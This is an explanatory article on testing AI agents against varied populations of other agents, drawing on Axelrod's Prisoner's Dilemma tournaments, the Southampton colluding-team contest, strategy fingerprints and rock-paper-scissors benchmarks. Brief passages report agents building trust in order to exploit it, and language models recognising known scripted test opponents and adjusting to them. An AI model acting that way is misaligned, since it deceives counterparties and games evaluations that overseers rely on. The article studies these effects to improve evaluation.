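# How AI agents are evaluated against diverse populations of other agents

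## Why one average score is not enough

Multi-agent evaluation tests an AI agent by having it interact with other agents. The agent bargains over a price, plays a game against rivals or works with a partner on a task, and the tester records how well it does. Researchers test reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error in a simulated world, and agents that run on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. The practice has roots in game theory, particularly in computer tournaments that date back to 1980.

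Most benchmarks use a fixed task, such as a set of photographs that every image classifier must label. Other agents, however, react to what the tested agent does. A low offer changes the counter-offer, and a broken agreement can sour every later round. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) observes that any change in how one agent acts changes the environment of the agents around it, so a way of playing that works against one fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) adds that performance in such games exists only in relation to other players, and that a good result against one opponent may be misleading about the next. A score of 60 for a seller therefore describes how that seller did with a particular buyer.

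The *focal agent* is the agent under test. A *counterparty* is any other agent it meets in the test, called an opponent when their interests conflict and a partner or teammate when they coincide. The *test population* is the set of counterparties together with the weight each one receives in the result. A *condition* is anything else the tester varies, such as the rules, the role, the payoffs or who moves first. An *episode* is one complete run of a game. Because agents often act partly at random, testers average scores over many episodes before they trust a number. Each cell of a *payoff table* holds the row agent's average score when it meets the column agent.

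An agent's payoff can depend as much on its conditions as on its skill. A seller with low costs and an eager buyer will usually earn more than a seller without them, however well the second one argues. GLEE, an online platform on which language agents bargain, trade and persuade, corrects for this before comparing agents. According to *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GLEE converts each payoff into a percentile among outcomes from the same configuration and role.

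### Two agents with the same average

A hypothetical test population has three members: a cooperator that always cooperates, a reciprocator that returns whatever treatment it gets, and an exploiter that takes as much as it can. Two focal agents, A and B, each play against all three.

| | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Average | Average with a second exploiter | Average with a second cooperator |
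|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

The agents tie on the original three counterparties. Adding a second exploiter to the population lowers B's average to 2.25, so A wins. Adding a second cooperator instead raises B's average to 3.5, so A loses. The ranking changes even though both agents and every score in the original table stay the same.

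If *c* is the share of cooperators and *r* the share of reciprocators, B averages 5*c* + 4*r*, while A averages 3 whatever the shares. If cooperators and reciprocators are equally common, B scores higher than A exactly when exploiters make up less than a third of the population. Using equal weights amounts to guessing that a third of the agents B will meet are exploiters, so it is not a neutral choice.

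*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with ordinary tasks. Three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a fourth task that is nearly a copy of the third reverses the order, so that the first agent falls to last with 84 and the third leads with 88. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that the problem is more serious when agents face one another. In their second example, three agents beat each other in a circle, so all have the same Elo rating (a number that summarises wins and losses). Adding a second copy of one agent moves another's rating to −63 and the third's to +63. Whoever assembles the population can therefore change the result, deliberately or by accident.

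These are toy numbers, but the effect also appears in measured results. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested "selectors", procedures that decide before each round which of ten language models should play. In one game, Cournot Duopoly, two firms each choose how much to produce, and scores range from 0 to 100. The Thompson sampler, a simple selector that learns from past rewards, scored 39.4 when each opponent was one fixed model and 47.1 when the opponents were other selectors. The score of a second selector, the Causal LLM Router, fell from 27.1 to 19.7, and a third selector's score hardly changed. No single correction could therefore convert scores from one pool of opponents to the other, and Mammadli and colleagues warn readers not to compare scores between the two pools.

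Scores within a pool of agents can also hide how weak most of its members are. *Cattle Trade* (2026), a benchmark of bluffing, bidding and bargaining, tested language models in games against one another and in mixed games with hand-written programs. In the mixed games, four of the language models had lower mean scores than every program. Games between language models alone would not have shown this, because they would have ranked those four only against other language models.

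Sometimes nobody chooses the population an agent is tested against. The five agents that Zhang and colleagues entered on GLEE played nearly 300,000 games in 15 days against whichever other entrants were there. Under the team's coding rules, opponents behaved as hardliners in 44.6% of the negotiation games and 11.0% of the bargaining games. An agent's average negotiation score therefore depends heavily on how it does against hardliners, while its average bargaining score depends on this much less, and the averages alone don't show this difference.

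### Three questions for one payoff table

It helps to ask what the tester wants to know, because A and B look different depending on the answer.

A developer who has some idea of which agents theirs will meet can measure how it does *on average in an expected population*. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a "population return", the mean return per episode against a bot drawn at random with equal chances. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) does something similar for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. It adds each new agent to a fixed set of baseline agents, draws all seven players at random from that set, and plays 1,000 games. It uses this method because head-to-head matches had proved a poor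 guide. An agent that specialises in exploiting imitators of human play can do very well against imitators and less well against everyone else. The average is a sensible summary as long as the expected population resembles the real one, and the choice between A and B depends on whether it does.

Another measure is the agent's score with its worst counterparty. Garnelo and colleagues write the performance of agent *v* as the minimum of φ(*v*, *w*) over every possible *w*, where φ(*v*, *w*) is the score of *v* against agent *w*. On the three counterparties in the table, A's minimum is 3 and B's is 0. Adding a second copy of any counterparty changes neither minimum, though it can distort a mean.

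The worst-case score also has drawbacks. Testers can try only some of the possible counterparties, and the lowest score among those can never be lower than the lowest score among all of them. Any error from this limited testing therefore makes the agent's worst case look better than it is. Garnelo and colleagues conclude that a test population should be strategically diverse, since a diverse population is more likely to contain something close to the strategy that hurts the focal agent most. Choosing an agent by its worst case can also be too cautious. If exploiters are rare, a developer who picks A for its safe minimum gives up two points with every cooperator and one with every reciprocator, and gets little in return.

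No single number can show how the agent's behaviour changes from one type of counterparty to another. That requires a *profile*, which describes the agent by several numbers, one for each counterparty type, condition or inferred ability. The simplest profile is the agent's row in the payoff table, which is 3, 3, 3 for A and 5, 4, 0 for B. A more ambitious profile estimates the abilities behind the scores. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a capability profile as the levels of an agent's capabilities across several dimensions. They want such profiles because overall scores hide particular strengths and weaknesses.

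A reader can use the profile in B's row to calculate B's average for any mixture of cooperators, reciprocators and exploiters, including mixtures nobody considered when the test was run, but can't recover the profile from the average. The profile doesn't cover types that were missing from the test, and a fourth type of counterparty might treat A worse than these three did.

### Score and behaviour

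The scores in the cells so far are a poor record of how agents behave. Suppose two agents each play twelve rounds in which they propose how to split 10 coins, and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. The first always offers an even split, the counterparty always accepts, and each side ends with 60. The second always demands 6, is refused twice, and also ends with 60. A table of focal scores shows the same result for both agents, even though the second agent's counterparty ends with only 40 and 20 coins go to nobody.

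To address part of this, Leibo and colleagues propose that testers also check whether the counterparties' average return falls when the focal agents arrive. Testers can also check how evenly any gain or harm is spread. Leibo and colleagues suggest that harm to the simulated counterparties may indicate how the focal agents would affect people.

Other evaluations record the actions themselves. Chicken is a game in which each player either dares or swerves, and two players who both dare get the worst outcome. Mammadli and colleagues recorded how often each language model dared. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did. The daring model scored 69.6 in that pool, and the other two scored above 87. In a pool where everyone else swerves, daring scores highest, so the ranking would flip. Someone who knows how often new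 opponents dare can use the model's dare rate to predict roughly how it will do against them, but can't do this from its score alone.

Scores can mislead more easily in repeated games. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3-BENCH* that an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the resulting trust at a critical moment, and that its cooperation rate or final payoff can still make it look well-intentioned. Their benchmark of 24 games separately scores an agent's actions, written reasoning and messages. On the hardest games, which involve private information and hidden roles, GPT-5 pro and a group of human players scored similarly for their actions and results (82.2 and 80.7), but the model scored lower for communication (66.8, compared with 84.7 for the humans).

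Measures of behaviour need more interpretation than payoffs, which come straight from the rules of the game, and any faults in that interpretation carry over into the measures. In M3-BENCH another language model grades the reasons and messages, and Xie and colleagues accept that a written reason may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to label conduct as assertive, accommodating, coercive and so on, which makes the labels reproducible, but no independent human coders have checked them. It is sensible to report both payoffs and behaviour, particularly as they can rank agents differently. Tešić and colleagues found that some lower-scoring entries in a contest on cooperation showed stronger cooperative abilities than entries above them.

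### Where counterparties come from

The easiest counterparty to obtain is a copy of the focal agent. Testing against copies is called *self-play*, and it can be badly misleading because copies share the same habits. *Cross-play* pairs the focal agent with agents developed separately. The Diplomacy researchers cite an earlier finding that two agents trained independently and equally well may each look very weak in a population of copies of the other, because each has learned a workable way of playing that is incompatible with the other's.

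Testing against separately developed counterparties is not enough if the focal agent's developers know them in advance. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of the field, notes that a standard set of opponents makes results easier to compare, but developers can tune their systems to the set once they know it. Evaluators usually address this by using *held-out* counterparties, which the focal agent's developers cannot access until the test. For *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), researchers set aside 13 evaluation agents of differing skill and style, and the agents in training never optimised their play against them.

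Testers get the other agents from five main sources. The first is models of humans, such as the human-like agents in the Diplomacy population, which stand in for people because people are slow and expensive to recruit. Current language models can also play one another, as in the test by Mammadli and colleagues, where each of ten models met every other. A third source is reinforcement learning, which Leibo and colleagues used to train agents for more than 80 test scenarios without writing each character by hand. Testers can also write scripts that follow a rule anyone can read, like the always-defecting and randomly acting players in M3-BENCH. Finally, other researchers can submit entries they want to win with, as they did in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments.

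## Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

The best-known test of agents against a varied population is a pair of tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

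When the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did earlier. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing the next move based on the history so far. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) shows that no strategy is best against every opponent if later moves matter enough. For example, the best response to a program that always defects is to defect every time, but the best response to one that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is never to defect. Axelrod couldn't determine a winner from theory alone, so he asked people to submit programs and had them play one another.

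### The two contests

| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 14, from five academic disciplines | 62, from six countries |
| Length of a match | 200 moves | Random, 151 moves on average |
| Score if both always cooperate | 600 | 453 |
| Tit for Tat's average | 504.5 | 434.7 |
| Runner-up's average | 500.4 | 433.9 |

Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts for the first contest, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He then sent a detailed analysis of the results to everyone who entered the second, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). Most of the new entrants were computer hobbyists who had seen announcements in journals for users of small computers. Each move in the second contest had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so no program could plan to defect safely on the final move.

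Both tournaments were round robins in which every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each pair played five matches, and a program's final score was its average score against all opponents, weighted equally.

Tit for Tat won both tournaments, the second by less than one point. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it to both tournaments, and it was the shortest program in each.

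Axelrod found that being "nice" separated the high-scoring programs in the first contest from the low-scoring ones. A nice program never defected first, except possibly in the last few moves. The eight nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. In the second contest, the correlation between niceness and score was 0.58.

Tit for Tat's scores in the first contest varied widely. It scored 600 with several of the nice programs but only 225 with Joss, a near copy of itself that also defects one time in ten after the other player cooperates. In one of their matches, Joss defected without provocation on the sixth move. Tit for Tat retaliated, Joss retaliated in turn, and the two kept alternating defections. After Joss defected without provocation again on move 25, both defected on every remaining move.

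### How one entry decided the winner

The nice programs all scored about 600 with one another, so their ranking depended on their scores with the other programs. Axelrod calls two of those other programs "kingmakers", and the more important was Downing. It estimated how likely the counterparty was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the moves it expected to give the best long-run score. It initially assumed that the counterparty would not respond to its moves, so it defected on the first two. Tit for Tat and the runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, reacted in a way that got Downing to cooperate again, and they scored 597 and 601 with it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 with it.

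Dropping the scores against Downing, one of the 15 counterparties, from Axelrod's published table changes the winner. If every other score stays the same, Tit for Tat averages about 498, and Rudy Nydegger's entry, which came third in the contest but scored only 158 with Downing, wins with an average of about 509.

Axelrod also identified three programs that would have won the tournament instead of Tit for Tat if anyone had submitted them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its counterparty defects twice in a row. Axelrod had mailed it to contestants as a sample entry. Another, a version of Downing that started out optimistic about its counterparties, would have averaged 542 points.

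Contestants read about Tit for Two Tats and the revised Downing in Axelrod's report and entered them in the second contest, where Tit for Two Tats came 24th and the revised Downing finished in the bottom half. Other contestants who had read the report wrote programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, Tester, defects on the first move. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Tester never defects twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliates. Tester came only 46th, but it lowered the scores of entries that would have done well a year earlier.

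### Five entries in place of 63

The full payoff table of the second contest has 63 rows and 63 columns, counting Random. Axelrod looked for a shorter description using stepwise regression, a method that builds a prediction formula by adding the most useful predictors one at a time. He found that a program's scores with five counterparties were enough to predict its average over all 63:

*T* = 120.0 + 0.202*S*₆ + 0.198*S*₃₀ + 0.110*S*₃₅ + 0.072*S*₄₆ + 0.086*S*₂₇

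Here *T* is the predicted average, *S*₆ is the program's score with the entry that finished sixth, and so on. Tit for Tat scored 453, 453, 453, 452 and 446 with these five entries, so the formula predicts an average of about 422. Its actual average was 434.7. Across all programs, the formula accounts for 96% of the variance in the averages.

None of the five programs on Axelrod's panel finished in the top five. An evaluator would have learned little about the other nice programs from a panel of the five best, because all five were nice and two nice programs always scored exactly 453 with each other. Three members of Axelrod's panel are nice, and they are mainly useful for testing whether the focal agent can keep cooperation going. Nice programs differ only in their scores with the other two, Tester and Tranquilizer. Tranquilizer cooperates for a dozen moves or more before it starts to defect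 occasionally.

The panel is much better at separating strong programs from weak ones than at ordering the strong ones. The program that finished sixth matched Tit for Tat's scores with four of the five representatives and was one point behind with the fifth. The formula therefore predicts average scores less than a tenth of a point apart for the two programs, but their real averages differed by nine points. Axelrod also notes that the top programs tended to do better than the formula predicted.

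The 96% is probably somewhat too high. Axelrod chose the five from 63 candidates and measured the fit on the same 63 averages, so some of the fit may be luck. A stricter test would be to use the panel to predict the results of programs that had no part in choosing it. Even a panel that passed would be a substitute only for this population, and it could fail to represent a new kind of counterparty at all.

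### Changing the weights

Axelrod next asked whether Tit for Tat would still have won if some kinds of program had been more common. He took each representative to stand for a constituency of similar programs, and treated whatever the formula left unexplained as a sixth constituency. He then recalculated the tournament results six times, each time making one constituency five times as large. The correlation between the new and original scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and Tit for Tat won five of the six recalculated tournaments.

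Tit for Tat came second in the replay where Axelrod gave more weight to Revised State Transition, the entry that had finished 30th. Revised State Transition modelled its opponent from the outcome of the previous move and played whatever seemed best against that model. Robert Leyland's program, which had originally finished 49th, won that replay. It cooperated at first and then tested how much it could get away with, and it scored 90 points more than Tit for Tat did against Revised State Transition. The replay added four extra shares of Revised State Transition, each with a weight of 0.198, so Leyland's program gained about 71 points on Tit for Tat, more than its original deficit of 50.

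The replays suggest that a modest error in the weights would not change the general ranking much, although one program could move from 49th to first. They can't show what would happen with different entries, because they only reweight the original programs. Tit for Two Tats might have looked just as robust in a similar exercise on the first contest.

For a further check, Axelrod let the results themselves set the weights. In his *ecological simulation* every program starts with an equal share of the population. Its share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its average score and divided by the average score of the whole population, so a program that scores twice as much as another grows twice as fast. No new programs appear. (Later methods set the weights by computing an equilibrium of the payoff table.)

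By the fiftieth generation, the programs from the bottom third of the contest had almost disappeared. Harrington, the only program in the original top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. It then ran out of programs to exploit and was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat held the largest share throughout.

The simulation can show whether a high score depends on weak counterparties that people may stop using. It would be a poor way to choose a test panel, though, because once only nice programs remain, they all cooperate and score the same. A newcomer that tolerates exploitation would then look as good as Tit for Tat. Tester and Tranquilizer, the counterparties that expose the difference, would have very small shares by then.

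### Objections and replies

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied a different format to the scores from Axelrod's first contest. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for Tat, written by Anatol Rapoport, reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%. The program co-written by the paper's lead author, Amnon Rapoport, had come sixth in the original contest and won 24.8% of the new tournaments.

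These figures show that the winner depends on the format, but they are weaker evidence about which strategy is better. About 85% of the finalists were nice programs, whose scores with one another ranged from 594 to 602. These small differences came from what each program did in the last few moves. Axelrod had removed this endgame effect from the second contest, so a final between nice programs there would have ended in an exact tie. Nice programs also kept their advantage in the two-stage format, winning 99.7% of the tournaments.

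Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit for Tat defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never outscore an opponent, and it came last with no wins. Scott Feld's entry, which placed 11th on points, came first with 12 wins. The correlation between the rankings by points and by wins was −0.10.

Axelrod anticipated this objection in his book. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both players can do well, and Tit for Tat succeeds by getting others to cooperate. Joss beat Tit for Tat by 241 to 236, while two copies of Tit for Tat playing each other scored 600 each. Counting wins would reward Joss for defecting, even though it would have scored more than twice as much by cooperating throughout. Wins would be the right measure only for a developer who cares about finishing ahead of each counterparty.

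The choice of payoffs is harder to defend. Rapoport and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that Axelrod gave no reason for picking 5, 3, 1 and 0. They cite simulations Kretz published in 2011 in which different payoffs produced different winners.

Later programmers have also produced stronger competitors. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about a study that revisits the second contest, describes a much larger tournament that researchers ran with every strategy available to them. The best of Axelrod's second-round entries came 16th, and almost all of the fifteen programs above it had been trained by reinforcement learning. If those programs trained against members of the same collection, part of their lead may come from familiarity with the test population. Testing against held-out counterparties addresses this problem. Tit for Tat's two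 wins do not make it the best strategy in general, and Axelrod himself had written that the results of a single tournament are not definitive.

### A team that entered many programs

A 2004 contest marking the anniversary of Axelrod's tournaments exposed a different weakness. Its rules allowed a competitor to submit several programs, and a team from the University of Southampton entered about 60 of the 223. The team's programs opened with an agreed sequence of moves to recognise one another. Some then cooperated while a teammate defected against them on every move, and defected against outsiders to hold down rivals' scores. The team's leading programs took the top three places, and many of the programs that helped them finished near the bottom.

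This works because a leader gets 5 points a move from a helper, compared with the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. If 50 of a leader's 222 counterparties are helpers, its average rises by 2 × 50/222, or about 0.45 points a move. That adds about 90 points over a 200-move match. In Axelrod's first contest, only 33 points separated first place from eighth.

The team broke no rule and found the best way to play the contest as it stood, but the ranking then measures how well a group of programs can coordinate and gives little evidence of how a leader would do without its helpers. Organisers can limit each team to one entry, or exclude matches between programs from the same team from the averages. They can also publish the whole payoff table, which makes it easy to spot a program that scores near 5 against one team's programs and ordinary scores against the rest, although entries disguised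 under several names are harder to catch.

### Strategy fingerprints

A tester can generate a family of opponents from a formula instead of relying on whoever enters a tournament. Daniel Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim did this to define a strategy's *fingerprint*. They alter Tit for Tat so that on each move it cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise copies the focal agent's previous move. The fingerprint is the focal agent's expected score per move, over a long match, for every combination of *x* and *y* that adds up to 1 or less.

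Against Always Defect, the altered Tit for Tat has only defections to copy, so it cooperates only when the random choice makes it, with probability *x*. Always Defect gets 5 on those moves and 1 on the rest, for an average of 5*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 4*x* per move. Against Always Cooperate, the altered Tit for Tat has only cooperation to copy, so it defects with probability *y*. Always Cooperate gets 0 on those moves and 3 on the rest, for an average of 3 − 3*y*. Always Defect therefore does better than Always Cooperate whenever 4*x* + 3*y* is greater than 2.

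Tit for Tat's own fingerprint takes one more step to calculate. Because Tit for Tat copies its counterparty, both players cooperate at the same long-run rate, *q*. The counterparty cooperates at random with probability *x* and copies a cooperation with probability (1 − *x* − *y*)*q*, so *q* = *x* + (1 − *x* − *y*)*q*, which simplifies to *q* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). The two players' moves in the same round are independent in the long run, so the average score is 3*q*² + 5*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)², or 1 + 3*q* − *q*².

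| Counterparty | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0, *y* = 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| *x* = 0.4, *y* = 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| *x* = 0.5, *y* = 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

Each of the three strategies comes first in at least one row. The top and bottom rows, Joss and Random, were also entries in Axelrod's first contest. In that contest, Tit for Tat averaged 1.1 points a move with Joss and 2.2 with Random, close to the 1.00 and 2.25 in the table. The contest average with Joss is slightly higher because it includes the early moves, before the two programs settle into constant defection, while the table's long-run average ignores them.

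A fingerprint is a detailed profile that doesn't depend on who enters the tournament, and different laboratories can run exactly the same test. But all the opponents it uses are variations on Tit for Tat. For example, a program that defects on the first move and then plays Tit for Tat has the same fingerprint as Tit for Tat wherever *x* or *y* is above zero, because the random moves eventually wipe out the effect of the opening. Yet against an opponent that never forgives a defection, Tit for Tat would score 3 points a move, while the other program would soon be scoring 1. A fingerprint is therefore best used alongside a panel that includes less forgiving opponents.

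### Classifying language models by strategy

Researchers have begun to label how language models play using the standard strategies from these tournaments. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. They generated artificial matches between programs playing these strategies, including a version in which 5% of moves were random errors, and trained several classifiers to identify the strategy from the sequence of moves. The most reliable classifier, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), was right about 94% of the time on the matches with errors.

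The team then applied the classifier to matches between language models, representing each round by the focal agent's move and the outcome of the previous round. They kept only matches in which the classifier assigned each player one strategy with a probability above 0.9. When a sequence fitted several strategies, they used written rules to add the other labels.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was Always Cooperate (31.7%), followed by Win-Stay Lose-Shift (29.6%). Mistral Large had the most even spread, from 29.9% for Tit for Tat to 19.7% for Always Defect. The labels also varied with the language of the prompt, even under identical rules, and Always Defect was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are of less interest now than the method.

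The 94% figure applies to artificial players whose strategy the team knew. Nobody knows the true strategy of a language model, if it has one, so the classifier's accuracy can't be measured in the same way on matches played by language models. The classifier can also assign only four labels, and the 0.9 threshold removes many of the matches in which a model did something else. It can also mistake a model's misunderstanding of the game for a strategy. In a related experiment where the payoffs were penalties, Huynh and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku had sometimes tried to maximize its penalty. A classifier given only the moves would have labelled this as defection.

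Language models may also recognise the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, note that strategies such as Tit for Tat are common in training data. They gave models the code of 239 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a counterparty that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names replaced, and 84.2% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. The test measures how well models read programs, and a model that passes it may play quite differently itself. But the results suggest that a capable model could identify a well-known scripted counterparty and adjust to it.

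The labels also depend on the counterparty, which is a more basic difficulty. If both players cooperate throughout a match, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift all fit either player's moves perfectly. A tester can separate them with a scripted counterparty that cooperates, defects once and then cooperates again. Always Cooperate keeps cooperating. Tit for Tat defects once and then cooperates again, while Win-Stay Lose-Shift switches to defection, gets 5 points and keeps defecting.

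## Rock-paper-scissors bots and the problem of ranking

In rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is always the other's loss, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players can do well. Every move beats one move and loses to another, so a player can only come out ahead by predicting what the opponent will do. Marc Lanctot, John Schultz and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark for learning agents in their 2023 paper *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

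An episode is 1,000 throws against the same opponent. A win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 1 and a tie adds nothing, so scores run from −1,000 to 1,000. The test population consists of 43 programs, or bots, from two competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Contestants entered 25 of them, and the other 18 are "seed bots" from the first competition. Some of the 43 are weak on purpose, and contestants knew in advance that they would meet such opponents.

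RockBot always plays rock, and RotateBot cycles through the three moves in order. CopyBot plays whatever beats its opponent's last move. Stronger bots build statistical models of the opponent or switch between several plans depending on which is working best. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, keeps several predictions of the opponent's next move. It derives six replies from each, including replies to an opponent that has predicted its move, and plays whichever would have scored best so far. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second competition by adding better predictors to the same design.

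### Return and exploitability

Lanctot and colleagues played every bot against every other and averaged the payoff for each pairing over 1,000 episodes. They compare agents on three measures. *Population return* is an agent's average payoff against a randomly drawn bot. *Within-population exploitability* is the most that any one of the 43 bots wins from the agent on average. The *aggregate score* is population return minus within-population exploitability.

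| Bot | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score | Rank by aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 | 1 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 | 2 |
| Shofar | 152.0 | 16.9 | 135.1 | 5 |
| HalBot | 212.4 | 176.2 | 36.2 | 15 |
| RandBot | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 17 |
| RockBot | −610.1 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.1 | 42 |
| AntiFlatBot | −648.4 | 999.0 | −1,647.4 | 43 |

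Greenberg has the highest return, at 288.15, and AntiFlatBot has the lowest, at −648.42. AntiFlatBot exploits one other bot as fully as possible and does terribly against the rest. HalBot has the fourth-highest return but ranks 15th on the aggregate score because it loses 176 points to one opponent. Only five of the other bots do worse than Greenberg against every opponent. Each of the remaining 37 does at least as well as Greenberg against at least one opponent.

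RandBot picks each move with equal probability. Whatever the opponent does, RandBot wins a third of the throws, loses a third and ties a third, for an expected score of zero. More generally, suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with fixed probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. An opponent who always plays paper gains *r* − *s* per throw, one who always plays rock gains *s* − *p*, and one who always plays scissors gains *p* − *r*. All three gains are zero or less only if *r*, *p* and *s* are equal, so equal probabilities are the only fixed ones that no opponent can exploit. (RandBot's measured exploitability of 1.2 is noise, since it is the largest of 43 slightly inaccurate averages.)

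The same calculation explains why random play is a poor entry. RandBot's expected score against RockBot is also zero, while a competent predictor takes nearly 1,000 points from RockBot. RandBot ranks 27th on return but 17th on the aggregate, because many of the bots with higher returns lose heavily to at least one opponent.

The aggregate score gives equal weight to a point of exploitability and a point of return. If exploitability were weighted a quarter more, RandBot would rank above HalBot. Lanctot and colleagues accept that other weights may suit other uses.

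True exploitability is harder to measure because it is a bot's loss to the best possible opponent, not just to the best of the 43 bots. To estimate how much testing within the population misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight reinforcement-learning opponents against each bot. On average, the most successful of the eight won 420 points from each bot, while the most successful bot in the population won 316. Testing within the population therefore revealed about three-quarters of the weakness that the trained opponents exposed, and even they may have missed some.

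### How learning agents and language models did

The standard reinforcement-learning agents in the 2023 study trained against another agent of the same type and then played the bots. None reached an aggregate score of 10. A Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of how well each move has worked in each situation, had a return of −531 when it could see only the previous throw. It played almost like RandBot when it could see the last ten. Regularized Nash Dynamics, a method designed to approach unexploitable play, scored between −50 and −25. It was hard to beat but won little from weak opponents.

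Two other approaches did much better without training on the bots. One, which reached an aggregate of 148.5, started from simple rules, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, and shifted towards the rules that would have scored best recently. The other used Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind. The researchers gave the model the history of moves, took its most likely prediction of the opponent's next move, and played the move that beats it.

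| Chinchilla model | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 110.1 | 323.0 | −212.9 |
| 1 billion | 177.2 | 174.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 198.6 | 165.4 | 33.2 |
| 70 billion | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

The largest model would have placed fourth among the bots. Return hardly changed between the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, so a leaderboard of average scores would have shown almost no progress, even though exploitability fell by nearly three-quarters.

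The published scores against individual bots also show that about two-thirds of the largest model's return comes from six very predictable bots. It won between 846 and 1,000 points against each of them, but lost to Greenberg and Iocaine Powder. An evaluator who left out those six bots would report a much lower return for the same model.

The figure of 45.8 understates how badly this agent can be beaten. The agent always plays the move that beats its single most likely prediction, with no randomness, so an opponent with a copy of the model could work out each move in advance and win all 1,000 throws. None of the 43 bots could do this, so the test did not reveal the weakness. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) uses an opponent much closer to the worst case, a program that knows the probability the language model gives each move. If the model gives rock a 90%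 probability, the program plays paper. Models with extra training to follow instructions and suit human preferences did worse in this test than models without it. As a possible explanation, the study examines how strongly each model favours a single move.

The best learning agent in the 2023 study, PopRL, trained against the 43 bots and a second copy of itself. Its aggregate score of 247.0 put it just behind Iocaine Powder, but it was tested on the same bots it had trained against. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much this helped using a related agent. It averaged about 220 against the bots when it had trained on all of them, but only 120 to 130 against ten held-out bots when it had trained on the other 33. They repeated this with 50 different choices of held-out bots, so the drop is unlikely to come from one unlucky split. Training the agent to identify its opponent as well recovered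 roughly 11 to 16 points.

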